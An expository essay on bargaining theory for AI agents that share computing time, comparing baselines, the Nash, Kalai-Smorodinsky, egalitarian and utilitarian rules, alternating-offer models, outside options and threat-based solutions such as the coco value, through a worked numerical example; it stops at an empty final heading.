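# Baselines for fair cooperation between AI agents that bargain

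## The bargaining problem and three possible baselines

A bargaining problem arises when two parties can both gain by cooperating in more than one way but prefer different ways. Employers and unions face one when they negotiate pay, and so do states when they negotiate trade. Nash (1950) started the modern theory with *The Bargaining Problem*. He tried to determine how much each side should expect to gain from bargaining, assuming that both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

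Developers now hand some of this work to AI agents, programs that act for a person or a company. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) lists supply-chain contracts, radio spectrum, legal disputes and diplomacy among the settings where such agents increasingly mediate by proposing a division that the parties can accept or reject.

Most accounts of a fair deal are based on what each side gains from it. A side's gain is its payoff under the deal minus some other payoff, and most of the difficulty is in choosing that other payoff. The *baseline* is the pair of these other payoffs, one for each side. It could be what happens if the talks fail, a starting point that people judge fair, or what each side could take by refusing to cooperate. Two agents can agree on every fact about their situation and still consider different deals fair because they use different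 baselines.

### Two agents and twelve hours

Agents A and B share 12 hours of computing time. Each hour is worth $10 to A and $5 to B. A *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to an agent, here in dollars, and each pair of payoffs lists A's first. If each agent uses six hours, the payoffs are (60, 30). If A uses all twelve, they are (120, 0), and if B does, they are (0, 60).

*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) defines the *feasible set* as the payoffs that all parties can attain simultaneously, which here means every pair of payoffs that the two agents can reach together. If the agents can trade only hours, each hour that moves from A to B costs A $10 and brings B $5. A *side payment*, money that one agent pays the other as part of the deal, makes better outcomes possible for both. If each agent starts with six hours and A pays B $45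 for all of B's hours, A earns $120 and keeps $75, and both agents are $15 better off.

The agents can improve any division in this way until A has all the hours. The remaining outcomes form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which neither agent can gain unless the other loses. Here the frontier consists of the pairs that add up to 120. Since A has all the hours at every point on it, the agents only have to settle how much A pays.

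Suppose the pool's operator closes it if the agents fail to agree. Each agent would then rent computing time elsewhere, leaving A with $20 and B with $10. The *non-agreement outcome*, which is what actually happens to each side without a deal, is therefore (20, 10). Economists call a baseline used in a bargaining formula the *disagreement point* and write it *d*. The *surplus* is what an agreement adds to the baseline total, here 120 − 30 = 90. Nash showed that when money serves as a common measure of value, his solution gives each bargainer the same monetary gain over the baseline. Each agent therefore gets $45 on top of its fallback, and the result is (65, 55). To reach it, A uses all the hours and pays B $55. The best-known alternatives to Nash's formula give the same result in this simple case.

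For any baseline (*d*<sub>A</sub>, *d*<sub>B</sub>) in this example, an equal split of the surplus gives B

*d*<sub>B</sub> + (120 − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/2 = 60 + (*d*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)/2.

The payment depends only on the gap between the two baseline payoffs. A baseline of (60, 50) would produce the same $55 payment as (20, 10), although it leaves a surplus of only $10. B gains 50 cents for every dollar that its own baseline payoff rises or A's falls, which is why threats can be profitable.

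The $20 and the $10 are also *outside options*, meaning what an agent can get by leaving the negotiation and dealing elsewhere. Negotiation teachers call an agent's best outside option its BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on negotiation cases from business-school courses and computed each side's surplus as its payoff minus its BATNA. If the talks failed, each side received its BATNA. An agent's *reservation value* is the worst deal it will accept. B would do better to leave than to accept less than $10, so its reservation value should be at least $10, but B could set it at $40 and turn down deals that would have made it better off.

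An outside option is different from a non-agreement outcome, and the two coincide here only because the pool closes. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) complained that economic models had often "naively" used outside options as disagreement payoffs. They predicted from a strategic analysis that an outside option has no effect on the final deal unless a bargainer would take it, and the prediction did well in their experiment. Suppose that the pool stays open but idle while A and B keep talking. Neither earns anything in the meantime, so the baseline is (0, 0) and the equal split is (60, 60). Both agents prefer this to renting elsewhere, so neither can credibly threaten to leave, and the rental prices don't affect the split. A gets $5 less and B gets $5 more than when the pool closes, although the rental market is the same.

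### The same pool with other baselines

The pool may have a rule that entitles each agent to six hours, which both regard as fair. The baseline is then (60, 30). An agreement adds only $30 to the total, and each agent gets half, so the deal is (75, 45). The quotas are equal in hours, but A's six hours are worth twice as much as B's, so A starts $30 ahead and is still $30 ahead after the equal split.

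If nobody enforces the rules, each agent can keep to its quota, take as many hours as it can, or use none. The table gives the payoffs.

| | B keeps its quota | B grabs | B stands aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its quota** | (60, 30) | (0, 50) | (60, 0) |
| **A grabs** | (90, 10) | (10, 20) | (120, 0) |
| **A stands aside** | (0, 30) | (0, 60) | (0, 0) |

When both agents grab, A gets one usable hour, B gets four, and the other seven are wasted. Yet whatever B does, A earns more by grabbing than by either alternative, and the same holds for B. Without an agreement, two self-interested agents will therefore both grab and get (10, 20), even though both would prefer the (60, 30) from keeping to their quotas. Compared with mutual grabbing, an agreement again adds $90, and splitting that gain equally gives (55, 65).

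| Baseline | Baseline payoffs (A, B) | Surplus | A pays B | Final payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agreement, pool closes | (20, 10) | 90 | 55 | (65, 55) |
| Equal quotas | (60, 30) | 30 | 45 | (75, 45) |
| Mutual grabbing | (10, 20) | 90 | 65 | (55, 65) |

In each of these deals, A gets all twelve hours and the total is $120, so they are equally efficient and efficiency gives no reason to prefer one over another. They differ only in the payment, which varies by $20. That is a lot for an agent whose twelve hours would be worth $60 if it used them all itself.

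### What defection earns

*Defection* means breaking or ignoring a cooperative arrangement for one's own gain, which in the pool means grabbing. The phrase "what each agent could get by defecting" is ambiguous, because two pairs of numbers in the payoff table could fit it.

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the standard labels for games in which two players each either cooperate or defect. *Temptation* is the payoff from defecting against a player who cooperates, and *punishment* is the payoff when both defect. If keeping to the quota counts as cooperating, A's temptation payoff is $90 and its punishment payoff is $10, while B's are $50 and $20. Baumann also separates two motives for defecting, which he calls greed and fear. Greed is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, which is $30 for A and $20 for B. Fear is the loss that an agent avoids by defecting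 when the other defects too, which is $10 for each of them. Both agents have both motives, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose each agent insists on getting at least its temptation payoff. A could have had $90 and B could have had $50, but these add up to $140, and the pool is worth at most $120. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation* requires a bargaining problem to have at least one feasible outcome that gives every party at least its disagreement payoff, and the pair (90, 50) fails that condition. Applying the equal-split formula anyway gives a surplus of −20 and a split of (80, 40). Each agent would get $10 less than its minimum, so an agent that held to its baseline would refuse.

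The baseline would make no sense even if the temptation payoffs were small enough for the formula to work, such as 70 and 35, which total 105. Each agent gets its temptation payoff only if it grabs while the other keeps to its quota, so no course of action by the two agents produces both payoffs at once.

One could repair the claim by taking both payoffs from the same cell of the table. If A grabs and B keeps to its quota, the payoffs are (90, 10), and splitting the remaining surplus equally gives (100, 20). B could instead propose the cell in which it grabs alone, (0, 50), which leads to (35, 85). Both cells are possible outcomes, but they are poor forecasts of what happens without a deal, because in each, one agent keeps to its quota when it would earn more by grabbing too. Mutual defection avoids this problem, since neither agent can do better by changing only its own action. Its payoffs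 also occur together and leave a surplus to divide. So when "what each could get by defecting" serves as a joint baseline, it should mean the payoffs from mutual defection, (10, 20).

The temptation payoffs are still useful because they show how much an agent would gain by breaking an arrangement that the other side honours. That gain determines whether cooperation can last when the agents meet repeatedly.

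### What would happen, and what ought to count

Two of the three baselines in the example are forecasts of what would happen without a deal. Either the pool closes or the agents scramble for hours, depending on the operator. The third baseline, the quotas, is an entitlement, and it describes what would happen without a deal only if someone enforces it. People use the word "baseline" for both forecasts and entitlements, and so confuse what would happen if the agents made no deal with what ought to count as the starting point.

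The forecast and the entitlement were easy to mix up because they are the same in Nash's own example. Bill and Jack barter a book, a ball, a pen, a knife and other small things, and the baseline is that each keeps what he already owns, since Bill cannot simply take Jack's knife. Nash explicitly assumed that nothing one person does without the other's consent can affect the other's well-being. This assumption holds for a pool that closes, since A's rental does not affect B, but fails for a pool open to grabbing. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

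Philosophers met the same ambiguity in the study of coercion. Kiener's *Coercion* recounts Robert Nozick's 1969 argument that we can tell a threat from an offer only by comparing it with a baseline, which may be statistical (what one would normally expect to happen) or moral (what morality requires). In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, because the slave would normally be beaten, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, because no one should be treated that way.

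The pool has a much tamer version. Say that A and B have always grabbed, so that B expects $20, and A proposes that both keep to their quotas from now on if B pays it $5. B would end up with $25. That is $5 more than B expects, and $5 less than the six hours to which the rule entitles it. Nozick's way out was to use the course of events that the recipient prefers, which here means the quotas, so A's proposal is a threat. (Critics objected to giving the recipient's preferences this role.)

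Whatever its merits for coercion, the test is awkward for bargaining, because an agent can prefer one situation but get a better deal with another as the baseline. B prefers the quotas to the scramble, because it gets $30 under the quotas and $20 in the scramble. But B would rather bargain from the scramble, because A loses far more in it than B does. Splitting the gains over the scramble gives B $65, while splitting the gains over the quotas gives it $45.

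Political philosophers who derive moral rules from a hypothetical agreement need an answer to both questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes the starting situation as a "no agreement position", which people return to if they fail to agree, and says that contractarians also require it to be fair. If nothing constrains the starting situation, the outcome may follow what John Rawls called the principle "to each according to his threat advantage". But a theory that adds a moral constraint assumes some of the morality that the agreement was supposed to produce.

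In everyday bargaining, a social norm often sets the starting point. CORE Econ's *Cooperation, negotiation, and conflicts of interest* describes two friends who find a $100 note in an empty street. If their community shares lucky finds equally, a proposal of $50 each will probably be accepted. If the rule is "finders, keepers", the friend who picked up the note can start the bargaining as the owner of all of it.

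One response is to let the final allocation depend on both the status quo and the threat point, as Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977) do in *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*. In the pool, the quotas could be the status quo and mutual grabbing the threat. This approach is less precise than Nash's formula because it leads to a class of solutions instead of a single one.

Some uses of the formula involve no talks that could fail. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies bargaining theory to machine learning, where the players are groups of people for whom a predictive model works more or less well, and the disagreement point is the performance of a baseline predictor. The groups never negotiate. Somebody chose the baseline predictor, and the formula works just as it would with a real fallback. It would also work for the pool, whether a programmer entered (20, 10),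 (60, 30) or (10, 20). Asking the operator what happens when the talks fail can show that one of these pairs is wrong as a forecast, but not whether six hours each was a fair starting point.

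## Dividing the gains over non-agreement

Suppose A and B both accept (20, 10) as the disagreement point, because the pool closes if their talks fail. They still need a rule for dividing what an agreement adds. An equal split was the obvious answer with side payments, where each dollar one agent gained cost the other a dollar, but it is less obvious when the agents can trade only hours. If A uses *h* hours, the payoffs are (10*h*, 60 − 5*h*), so A gains 10*h* − 20 over the baseline and B gains 50 − 5*h*. Both gain when A gets more than two hours and fewer than ten.

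A *bargaining rule* maps the feasible set and the disagreement point to one pair of payoffs. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that one can interpret such a rule as either a prediction of what rational bargainers will do or an arbitrator's recommendation. Theorists compare rules by the *axioms*, or general properties, that each satisfies.

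### Four rules

Nash's rule picks the deal that maximises the product of the two gains,

(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*x*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>),

where *x* stands for the final payoffs and neither agent may end up below its baseline. In the pool, the product is (10*h* − 20)(50 − 5*h*), which peaks at six hours. A then gains $40 and B gains $20, so the product is 800 and the payoffs are (60, 30). At five hours or at seven, the product is only 750.

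Multiplying the gains looks arbitrary, but Nash derived the product from four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the deal lies on the Pareto frontier.
- *Symmetry*: if the agents' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the units or the zero point of one agent's payoffs does not change the actual deal.
- *Contraction independence*: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one is still available, it remains the choice.

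The pool illustrates the argument. Scale invariance lets us measure A's gain in units of $40 and B's in units of $20. The frontier is then a straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the agents' positions are interchangeable. Symmetry requires equal gains and efficiency requires a point on the line, which leaves only (1, 1), or six hours each. If A's software could use at most eight hours, the positions would no longer be interchangeable, but six hours each would still be possible, so by contraction independence it would remain the answer. Nash's proof extends this argument to any feasible set in which the agents may also agree on lotteries between deals. He rescaled the payoffs so that the product of the gains peaks at (1, 1), enclosed the feasible set in a larger symmetric one, and used contraction independence to show that (1, 1) is also the solution for the original set.

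Contraction independence is the contested step, because losing its best possible deals might seem to weaken A's claim. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms that leads to a different solution. Their rule starts from each agent's *aspiration payoff*, the most it could get while the other still receives its baseline payoff. Without the eight-hour limit, A could get up to $100 and B up to $50, gains of $80 and $40. The rule gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain, here one half, so A again uses six hours. With the limit, A can get at most $80, a gain of $60. Each agent now receives about 57 percent of its largest gain, which leaves A with 5.43 hours and the payoffs at (54.3, 32.9).

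Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with the requirement that an agent not lose when new deals become possible, as long as the other agent's aspiration payoff stays the same. Nash's rule can violate this requirement. Suppose two agents get nothing without a deal and can agree on (100, 0), (75, 75), (0, 100) or a lottery between them. Nash's rule selects (75, 75). If (100, 70) then becomes available, Nash's rule selects it, and the second agent drops from 75 to 70 because the pair has more options. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead selects a lottery worth about 77 to each agent.

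The *egalitarian rule*, which Kıbrıs traces to a 1977 paper by Kalai, gives both agents the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. Setting 10*h* − 20 equal to 50 − 5*h* gives 4.67 hours and payoffs of (46.7, 36.7), so each agent gains about $26.70. The rule satisfies symmetry and a slightly weaker form of efficiency, and adding the same amount to an agent's baseline and to all its other payoffs does not change the deal. It also satisfies a stronger monotonicity axiom, under which no agent loses when the feasible set grows. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule violates this axiom in the pool, where lifting A's eight-hour limit raises A's aspiration payoff and reduces B's payoff from $32.90 to $30.

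The *utilitarian rule* maximises the sum of the payoffs. Since every hour is worth more to A, A gets all twelve and the payoffs are (120, 0). B would refuse, because it would earn $10 if the talks failed. The sum doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so one has to add the baseline as a separate constraint to prevent such results. With that constraint, A gets ten hours and B gets exactly its $10.

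The table also includes the disagreement point (10, 20), which is what the agents get if the pool stays open and both grab hours.

| Rule | *d* = (20, 10) | Same *d*, A limited to 8 hours | *d* = (10, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6 hours for A, (60, 30) | 6 hours, (60, 30) | 4.5 hours, (45, 37.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6 hours, (60, 30) | 5.43 hours, (54.3, 32.9) | 4.5 hours, (45, 37.5) |
| Egalitarian | 4.67 hours, (46.7, 36.7) | 4.67 hours, (46.7, 36.7) | 3.33 hours, (33.3, 43.3) |
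| Utilitarian | 12 hours, (120, 0) | 8 hours, (80, 20) | 12 hours, (120, 0) |

Moving the baseline from (20, 10) to (10, 20) costs A an hour and a half under Nash's rule. For this frontier, the rule gives A

*h* = 6 + *d*<sub>A</sub>/20 − *d*<sub>B</sub>/10

hours. An extra dollar in either agent's baseline still brings that agent 50 cents, as it did with side payments. But the other agent's loss is no longer 50 cents. A dollar more in B's baseline costs A a full dollar, while a dollar more in A's baseline costs B only 25 cents, because an hour is worth twice as much to A.

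### Comparing one agent's payoff with another's

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules need payoffs that are comparable between agents. Suppose B's developer records B's payoffs in points, at two points to the dollar. The pool is the same, and the rules of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky still give A six hours. But the egalitarian rule now treats one point as equal to one dollar, which raises A's share from 4.67 hours to six. An hour is now worth ten dollars to A and ten points to B, so every division has the same total and the utilitarian rule no longer selects one.

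If the scores are amounts of money, one can convert them back. But a dollar may matter more to one agent's owner than to the other's, and if the scores measure how well an outcome satisfies somebody's goals, there may be no exchange rate. There is none in Nash's barter example. In his solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat, and gets the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 by the numbers in Nash's table, but that doesn't mean Bill did better, because Nash's scales for the two are arbitrary.

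Scale invariance does not protect against an agent that misreports its attitude to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country applying to join the European Union negotiates its tariff on EU goods. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. If both sides are risk-neutral, Nash's rule sets the tariff at half of the maximum. If the country is risk-averse, and so values each further increase in the tariff less, the tariff falls to one third of the maximum (0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule). The country therefore has a reason to hide its risk aversion. Kıbrıs cites a 1979 result by Crawford and Varian that, under Nash's rule, each agent does best to report as little risk aversion as it can, whatever the other reports.

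The rules also extend to more than two parties. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, apply them to optimisation problems with several equally good solutions, such as different ways to match the same number of patients with kidney donors. Their method picks a solution by lottery, so each agent's payoff is its chance of being selected, and the disagreement point is zero. In one example, the possible solutions select agent 1 alone, agents 2 and 3, or agents 2 and 4. The egalitarian rule gives each solution a probability of one third, which makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible. Maximising the Nash product gives agent 1's solution a probability of one quarter and the other two three eighths each, which lowers agent 1's chance and raises those of the other three agents.

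### Alternating offers and the Nash division

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes the bargaining process itself, which none of these rules does. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the model and its extensions. One player proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and, after a delay, makes a counteroffer. Earlier offers bind neither player, and the exchange can go on forever. Each round of delay reduces a payoff to a fraction δ (the *discount factor*) of its value.

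Rubinstein looked for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by abandoning at any stage of the talks. This rules out empty threats. If a player calls an offer final but would do better to keep bargaining after a refusal, the other player has no reason to believe the offer is final.

In the pool with side payments, the agents have $120 to divide. This calculation assumes that both earn nothing while they talk and have the same δ. An agent that refuses an offer becomes the proposer one round later, in the same position the other agent is in now. If a proposer can keep *x*, the responder can therefore expect δ*x* from refusing, so the proposer has to offer exactly that. The two shares add up to 120, so *x* = 120/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first proposer keeps $63.16 and the other agent gets $56.84. With δ = 0.99, which corresponds to much quicker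 offers, the shares are $60.30 and $59.70. As the delay between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches (60, 60), which is Nash's division from a baseline of (0, 0). In equilibrium, the responder accepts the first offer, so no time is lost.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares this model with one in which the players don't mind waiting but each refusal carries a risk that the talks break down. The outcomes of both models approach the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

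The breakdown model also shows why the product of the gains appears. If the agents again trade only hours, and each refusal carries a 10 percent risk that the pool closes and leaves them with (20, 10), a responder accepts if it gets 90 percent of the gain it could secure as the next proposer. Only one pair of proposals satisfies this condition for both agents: A asks for 6.21 hours, and B offers A 5.79. The gains are $42.10 and $18.95 under A's proposal, and $37.90 and $21.05 under B's. Each agent's gain under the other's proposal is 90 percent of its gain under its own, so the product is the same for both proposals, about 798. If the risk falls to 1 percent, the proposals move to 6.02 and 5.98 hours. They approach each other while their products stay equal, which can happen only around the peak of the product, at six hours.

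The result depends on several assumptions. If B's payoffs lose value twice as fast as A's, A gets two thirds of the money in the limit, because the more patient player has more bargaining power. If each round of delay instead costs each player a fixed sum, and the first proposer's cost is lower, the first proposer takes everything. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues also show that any division can be an equilibrium when two very patient players (δ above 0.99) divide a dollar and can only propose whole cents. They consider this case less realistic than the original, since they expect people to distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of patience. Any division can also be an equilibrium when three players take turns to propose and must all agree, if δ is at least one half.

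### Outside options as a floor

According to the abstract of the 1986 paper, the limit is the Nash solution only "with the proper disagreement point chosen". The survey by Binmore and colleagues distinguishes three ways talks can fail: a player walks out and takes its outside option, an outside event ends the talks, or the talks go on forever without a deal. These can have quite different payoffs.

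When impatience pushes the players towards a deal, the disagreement point is what they get while they keep talking. When the risk of an outside event does so, it is what they get after that event. If both matter, the survey puts agent *i*'s disagreement payoff at

λ*b*<sub>*i*</sub> / (λ + ρ<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is its payoff after a breakdown, λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur and ρ<sub>*i*</sub> is the rate at which delay erodes its payoff. Suppose the pool is idle during the talks, its operator may close it at any moment, and all three rates are equal. The disagreement point is then (10, 5), half of the closure payoffs, and with side payments the agents get (62.5, 57.5). That lies midway between the (65, 55) that they reach when failure means closure and the (60, 60) that they reach when nothing but delay is at stake.

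Outside options affect the split differently. Under the *outside-option principle*, they change it only if an agent would otherwise gain by leaving. While the pool sits idle, rentals worth $20 and $10 leave the split at (60, 60), because neither agent would gain by leaving. If A's outside option were worth $70, A would leave if offered $60, so B would have to offer $70, and the deal would be (70, 50). B would not need to offer more, because A would have no better alternative.

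If the outside options were instead entered as the disagreement point, (70, 10), the surplus would be $40 and the equal split would be (90, 30). A would get $20 more than it needs to stay in the negotiation. Under the outside-option principle, raising A's option from $20 to $60 doesn't change the split, and each dollar above $60 raises A's payoff by a dollar. Under the equal split from (*d*<sub>A</sub>, 10), each dollar added to *d*<sub>A</sub> raises A's payoff by 50 cents, starting from the first.

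The principle depends on when an agent can leave. In the standard version, a player can walk out only after it has refused an offer, so the other player always has a last chance to improve the terms. The survey mentions a 1987 model by Shaked in which a player can leave right after the other has refused *its* offer, as in a market where traders make quick deals by telephone. The threat "this is my final offer" is credible in only some equilibria of that model. The survey also calls it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in a somewhat different model.

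The experimental evidence is mixed. The principle did well in the outside-option experiment by Binmore and colleagues. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options, discount factors, the probability that the talks would end and who moved first, in all combinations. Their results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two conditions, behaviour tended to differ more. The two studies are compatible if the principle predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. That would justify preferring it to using outside options as the disagreement point, but not relying on it for the exact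 terms of a deal.

### When the default reverses the choice

In many negotiations, the agents choose among a few separate deals instead of a continuous range, and a change in the default can change which deal they choose. Suppose the pool's scheduler supports only two timetables, and side payments are impossible. One timetable gives each agent six hours, for payoffs of 60 to A and 30 to B. The other gives A four hours and B eight, for a payoff of 40 each.

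| Disagreement point | Product with six hours each | Product with four for A, eight for B |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 10) | 40 × 20 = 800 | 20 × 30 = 600 |
| (10, 20) | 50 × 10 = 500 | 30 × 20 = 600 |

The Nash product favours equal hours from the baseline (20, 10) and the other timetable from (10, 20), because the baseline changes the ratio between each agent's gains under the two timetables. From (20, 10), A's gain doubles under equal hours, which A prefers, while B's gain rises by only half under the other timetable, which B prefers. From (10, 20), B's gain doubles under the timetable it prefers, while A's rises by only two thirds.

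This becomes stranger when one agent's default is very bad. Suppose A owes a customer a $1,000 penalty if the talks fail, which makes the disagreement point (−1,000, 10). A's gain is 1,060 under its preferred timetable and 1,040 under the other, a difference of about 2 percent. B's gains are still 20 and 30, so the product is now larger under B's timetable. The $20 that A has at stake in the choice barely affects the result, because either deal also spares it the penalty. This is plausible as a prediction, since an agent that badly needs a deal tends to get poor terms, but it is harder to accept as an arbitrator's advice, because the agent that failure would hurt most has the least influence over the terms.

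### How far non-agreement should count

The main argument for using the non-agreement outcome as the baseline is that nobody has to accept a loss. As Kıbrıs notes, a deal needs everyone's consent, but any agent can bring about the disagreement outcome alone by refusing. If an arbitrator offered B less than the $10 it could get by renting elsewhere, B would refuse. This baseline is also easier to check than a claim about what each agent deserves.

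The main objection is that an unequal starting position leads to an unequal deal. With side payments, the final payoffs differ by exactly as much as the baseline payoffs do. If a discount from the rental company makes A's rental worth $50 instead of $20, the deal moves from (65, 55) to (80, 40). B gets $15 less, although A contributes nothing more and the agents use the hours as before. The result is the same whether A's owner earned the discount, got it by luck or got it through a family connection. This is true of all four rules, because each gives the same solution to any two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point. Kıbrıs reports that critics have long objected to this.

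Rubinstein's model doesn't answer the objection, and wasn't meant to. Binmore and colleagues write in their survey that the strategic theory has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be. The model can support (65, 55) as a forecast of what two rational agents would settle on if the pool is about to close, but someone can accept every step of the derivation and still find that split unfair.

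The argument that nobody should accept a loss only rules out deals that leave A with less than $20 or B with less than $10. With side payments, every efficient deal from (20, 100) to (110, 10) meets this condition. This justifies using the non-agreement outcome as a floor, which is how the outside-option principle treats the option to leave. It doesn't show that the agents should measure their gains from that floor and divide them equally, and the objection about inherited inequality applies to that further step. An arbitrator could respect the floor and still start from something else, such as the equal quotas, as long as the resulting deal left both agents better off than no deal.

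## Baselines set by what each side could do to the other

Neither agent can change the rental prices that gave the baseline (20, 10). If the pool stays open, however, the outcome without a deal depends on what A and B do after talks fail. An agent that sees this can plan what it would do then to influence the negotiation. Nash's 1953 extension of his theory deals with this case.

### Choosing a fallback with the deal in mind

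Nash's *variable-threat* model has three steps:

1. Each agent chooses a fallback action and commits to using it if the talks fail.
2. The payoffs from the two fallbacks become the disagreement point.
3. The agents divide the gains over that point by Nash's rule.

Both agents know about the third step when they take the first, so each picks the fallback that leads to its best final deal, given the other's fallback. The resulting disagreement point is called the *threat point*.

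With side payments, the deal depends only on the gap between the two fallback payoffs. So A wants its own fallback payoff to exceed B's by as much as possible, and B wants the reverse. An agent would even accept a fallback that costs it $5 if it costs the other agent more than $5. The table shows A's payoff minus B's for each pair of actions in the pool.

| | B keeps its quota | B grabs | B stands aside |
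|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its quota** | 30 | −50 | 60 |
| **A grabs** | 80 | −10 | 120 |
| **A stands aside** | −30 | −60 | 0 |

Grabbing is best for A in every column and for B in every row, so the threat point is (10, 20) and the deal is (55, 65). Each agent's best threat here is also the action it would take for its own profit if the talks failed. This is true of the pool but not of the model in general, which allows an agent to commit to an action it would never otherwise take.

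### The coco value

The contest over the gap is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Each side can guarantee itself a result at least as good as the game's *value*. The value here is −10, because A can keep the gap from falling below −10 and B can keep it from rising above −10.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, used this to write the result of variable-threat bargaining as a formula. If *T* is the highest total that the agents can reach together and *V* is the value of the game over the gap, then

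A gets (*T* + *V*)/2 and B gets (*T* − *V*)/2.

They called this the cooperative-competitive value, or *coco value*. In the pool, *T* is 120 and *V* is −10, which gives (55, 65). The name comes from splitting each pair of payoffs into a part that the players share and a part over which they compete. The quota payoffs (60, 30), for example, are the sum of (45, 45) and (15, −15). The coco value is the sum of what the players get by cooperating fully over the shared part and competing fully over the other.

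Kalai and Kalai's standard example, as it appears in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), has two hot-dog vendors who each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach. If both did, the first would earn $300 and the second $100. They earn the most together, $680, if the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport. The coco value gives the first $440 and the second $240, so the first pays the second $160 to go to the airport. Without side payments, Nash's rule would have them toss a coin for the beach, and they would earn $420 and $140 on average.

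Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten each proposed a solution for games of this kind. Nash's and Raiffa's solutions differ when side payments are not allowed, but all three solutions equal the coco value when they are. Kalai and Kalai offer the coco value mainly as a recommendation to an arbitrator, and do not claim that it describes how people bargain.

John Harsanyi extended Nash's idea to many players in 1963. In his approach, every possible coalition competes against everyone outside it, and each side tries to shift the gap between their total payoffs in its own favor. With side payments, a player's payoff is the average value of these contests for the coalitions that include it, taken first among coalitions of the same size and then across sizes. With two players, the value is −10 for A alone and 120 for A and B together, so A's payoff is again 55.

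With three players, the formula can oddly give a share to an agent that contributes nothing but could do damage. Suppose agent C can't use the pool but can, at no cost, destroy $30 worth of files that A keeps elsewhere. A alone against B and C is worth −40, A and B against C are worth 90, A and C against B are worth −10, and all three together are worth 120. Averaging gives A $40, B $65 and C $15, so C receives half the value of the files it could have destroyed.

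Harsanyi's method also covers games without side payments. It uses an exchange rate between the players' payoffs at which the division they would reach with money is also possible without it. When A and B can trade only hours, each of B's dollars counts double, because an hour is worth half as much to B as to A. With that weighting, each agent's best threat is still to grab. Equal weighted gains over (10, 20) then give (45, 37.5), the same result as Nash's rule.

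### Payment for harm that never happens

Now suppose there is no agent C, but B discovers how to delete files worth $40 to A. Deleting them would cost B nothing and earn it nothing. B adds the deletion to its fallback, so the threat point moves from (10, 20) to (−30, 20), and the split moves from (55, 65) to (35, 85). A still uses all twelve hours and B deletes no files, but A now pays B $85 instead of $65.

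Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, objects in the post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (2022) that a rule like this gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting the others. In a two-player game, a player with an option that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid receives $500 for having it, even with no interest in using it.

The incentive is strong in the pool because the ability to delete the other agent's files is worth $20 to either agent, whether or not the other has it too. If A alone has it, the split is (75, 45). If both have it, the threat point is (−30, −20) and the split returns to (55, 65). At a price of $15, each agent would do best to buy the ability whatever the other does, and both would end up $15 poorer with the same split as before. A would also pay up to $20 for a backup of its files, which is more benign but equally useless to the two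 agents together.

The coco value does account for what a threat would cost the agent that makes it. If deleting A's files cost B $10, the threat point would be (−30, 10) and the split (40, 80). If it cost B $40, the deletion would hurt B as much as A, and the split would be (55, 65) again. Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with a player who can lower the other's payoff from 2 to 0. If doing so leaves the player's own payoff unchanged, the coco value is (3, 1). If it lowers the player's own payoff by more than 2, the coco value is (2, 2).

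They contrast this with an older method that builds the baseline from each player's *security level*, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. That method gives (3, 1) in both cases because it calculates the two security levels separately and does not account for whether one player could keep the other's payoff low without hurting itself. In the pool, it would give (35, 85) even if deleting the files cost B $1,000.

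### The axiom about extra actions

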